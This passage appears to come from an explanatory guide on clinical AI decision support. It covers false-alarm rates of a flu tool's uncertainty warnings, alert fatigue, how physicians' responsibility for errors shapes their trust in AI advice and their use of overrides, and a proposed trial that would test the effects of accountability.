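| Tool's accuracy | Warnings about wrong advice (per 100 patients) | Warnings about right advice | Share of warnings that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 24 | 63% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 28.5 | 89% |

The warning distinguishes right advice from wrong equally well in both rows. But with the more accurate tool, about nine in ten warnings are false alarms, and the doctor may reasonably start to ignore them. Strong and colleagues found that frequent false alarms increased the work of reviewing an AI's output and disrupted clinicians' tasks. The designer should recalculate the share of false alarms after every update and raise the threshold for warnings if necessary.

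### Who answers for errors

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) notes that the World Medical Association's code requires physicians to take responsibility for medical decisions. This responsibility could make doctors check advice more carefully than online participants who stand to lose a few cents, but it could also make them defensive. If the patient's record shows that the tool wrote "I am not sure that this is flu", a doctor who wrongly accepts the diagnosis may be harder to defend. Doctors might then order more tests whenever that phrase appears, including unnecessary ones for patients whose diagnosis is probably right.

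Responsibility for mistakes doesn't affect everyone's trust in the same way. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), three participants distrusted an AI's advice because acting on a mistake could harm patients and staff. Another had no such worries and said, "I trust the system." In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, acute-care clinicians insisted on being able to override the AI. This ability protects patients only if clinicians can tell when to use it, and they have a reason not to use it if their hospital blames them for every mistaken override.

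Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test its effects. The flu tool's designer could test them by telling a random half of the doctors in a trial that a senior colleague will review their decisions and ask for their reasons. This would show whether accountability helps doctors spot wrong advice or only makes them reject more advice, right or wrong. If it only makes them reject more, a new explanation that looked safe in a trial without a reviewer could lead to many unnecessary tests in a real hospital.
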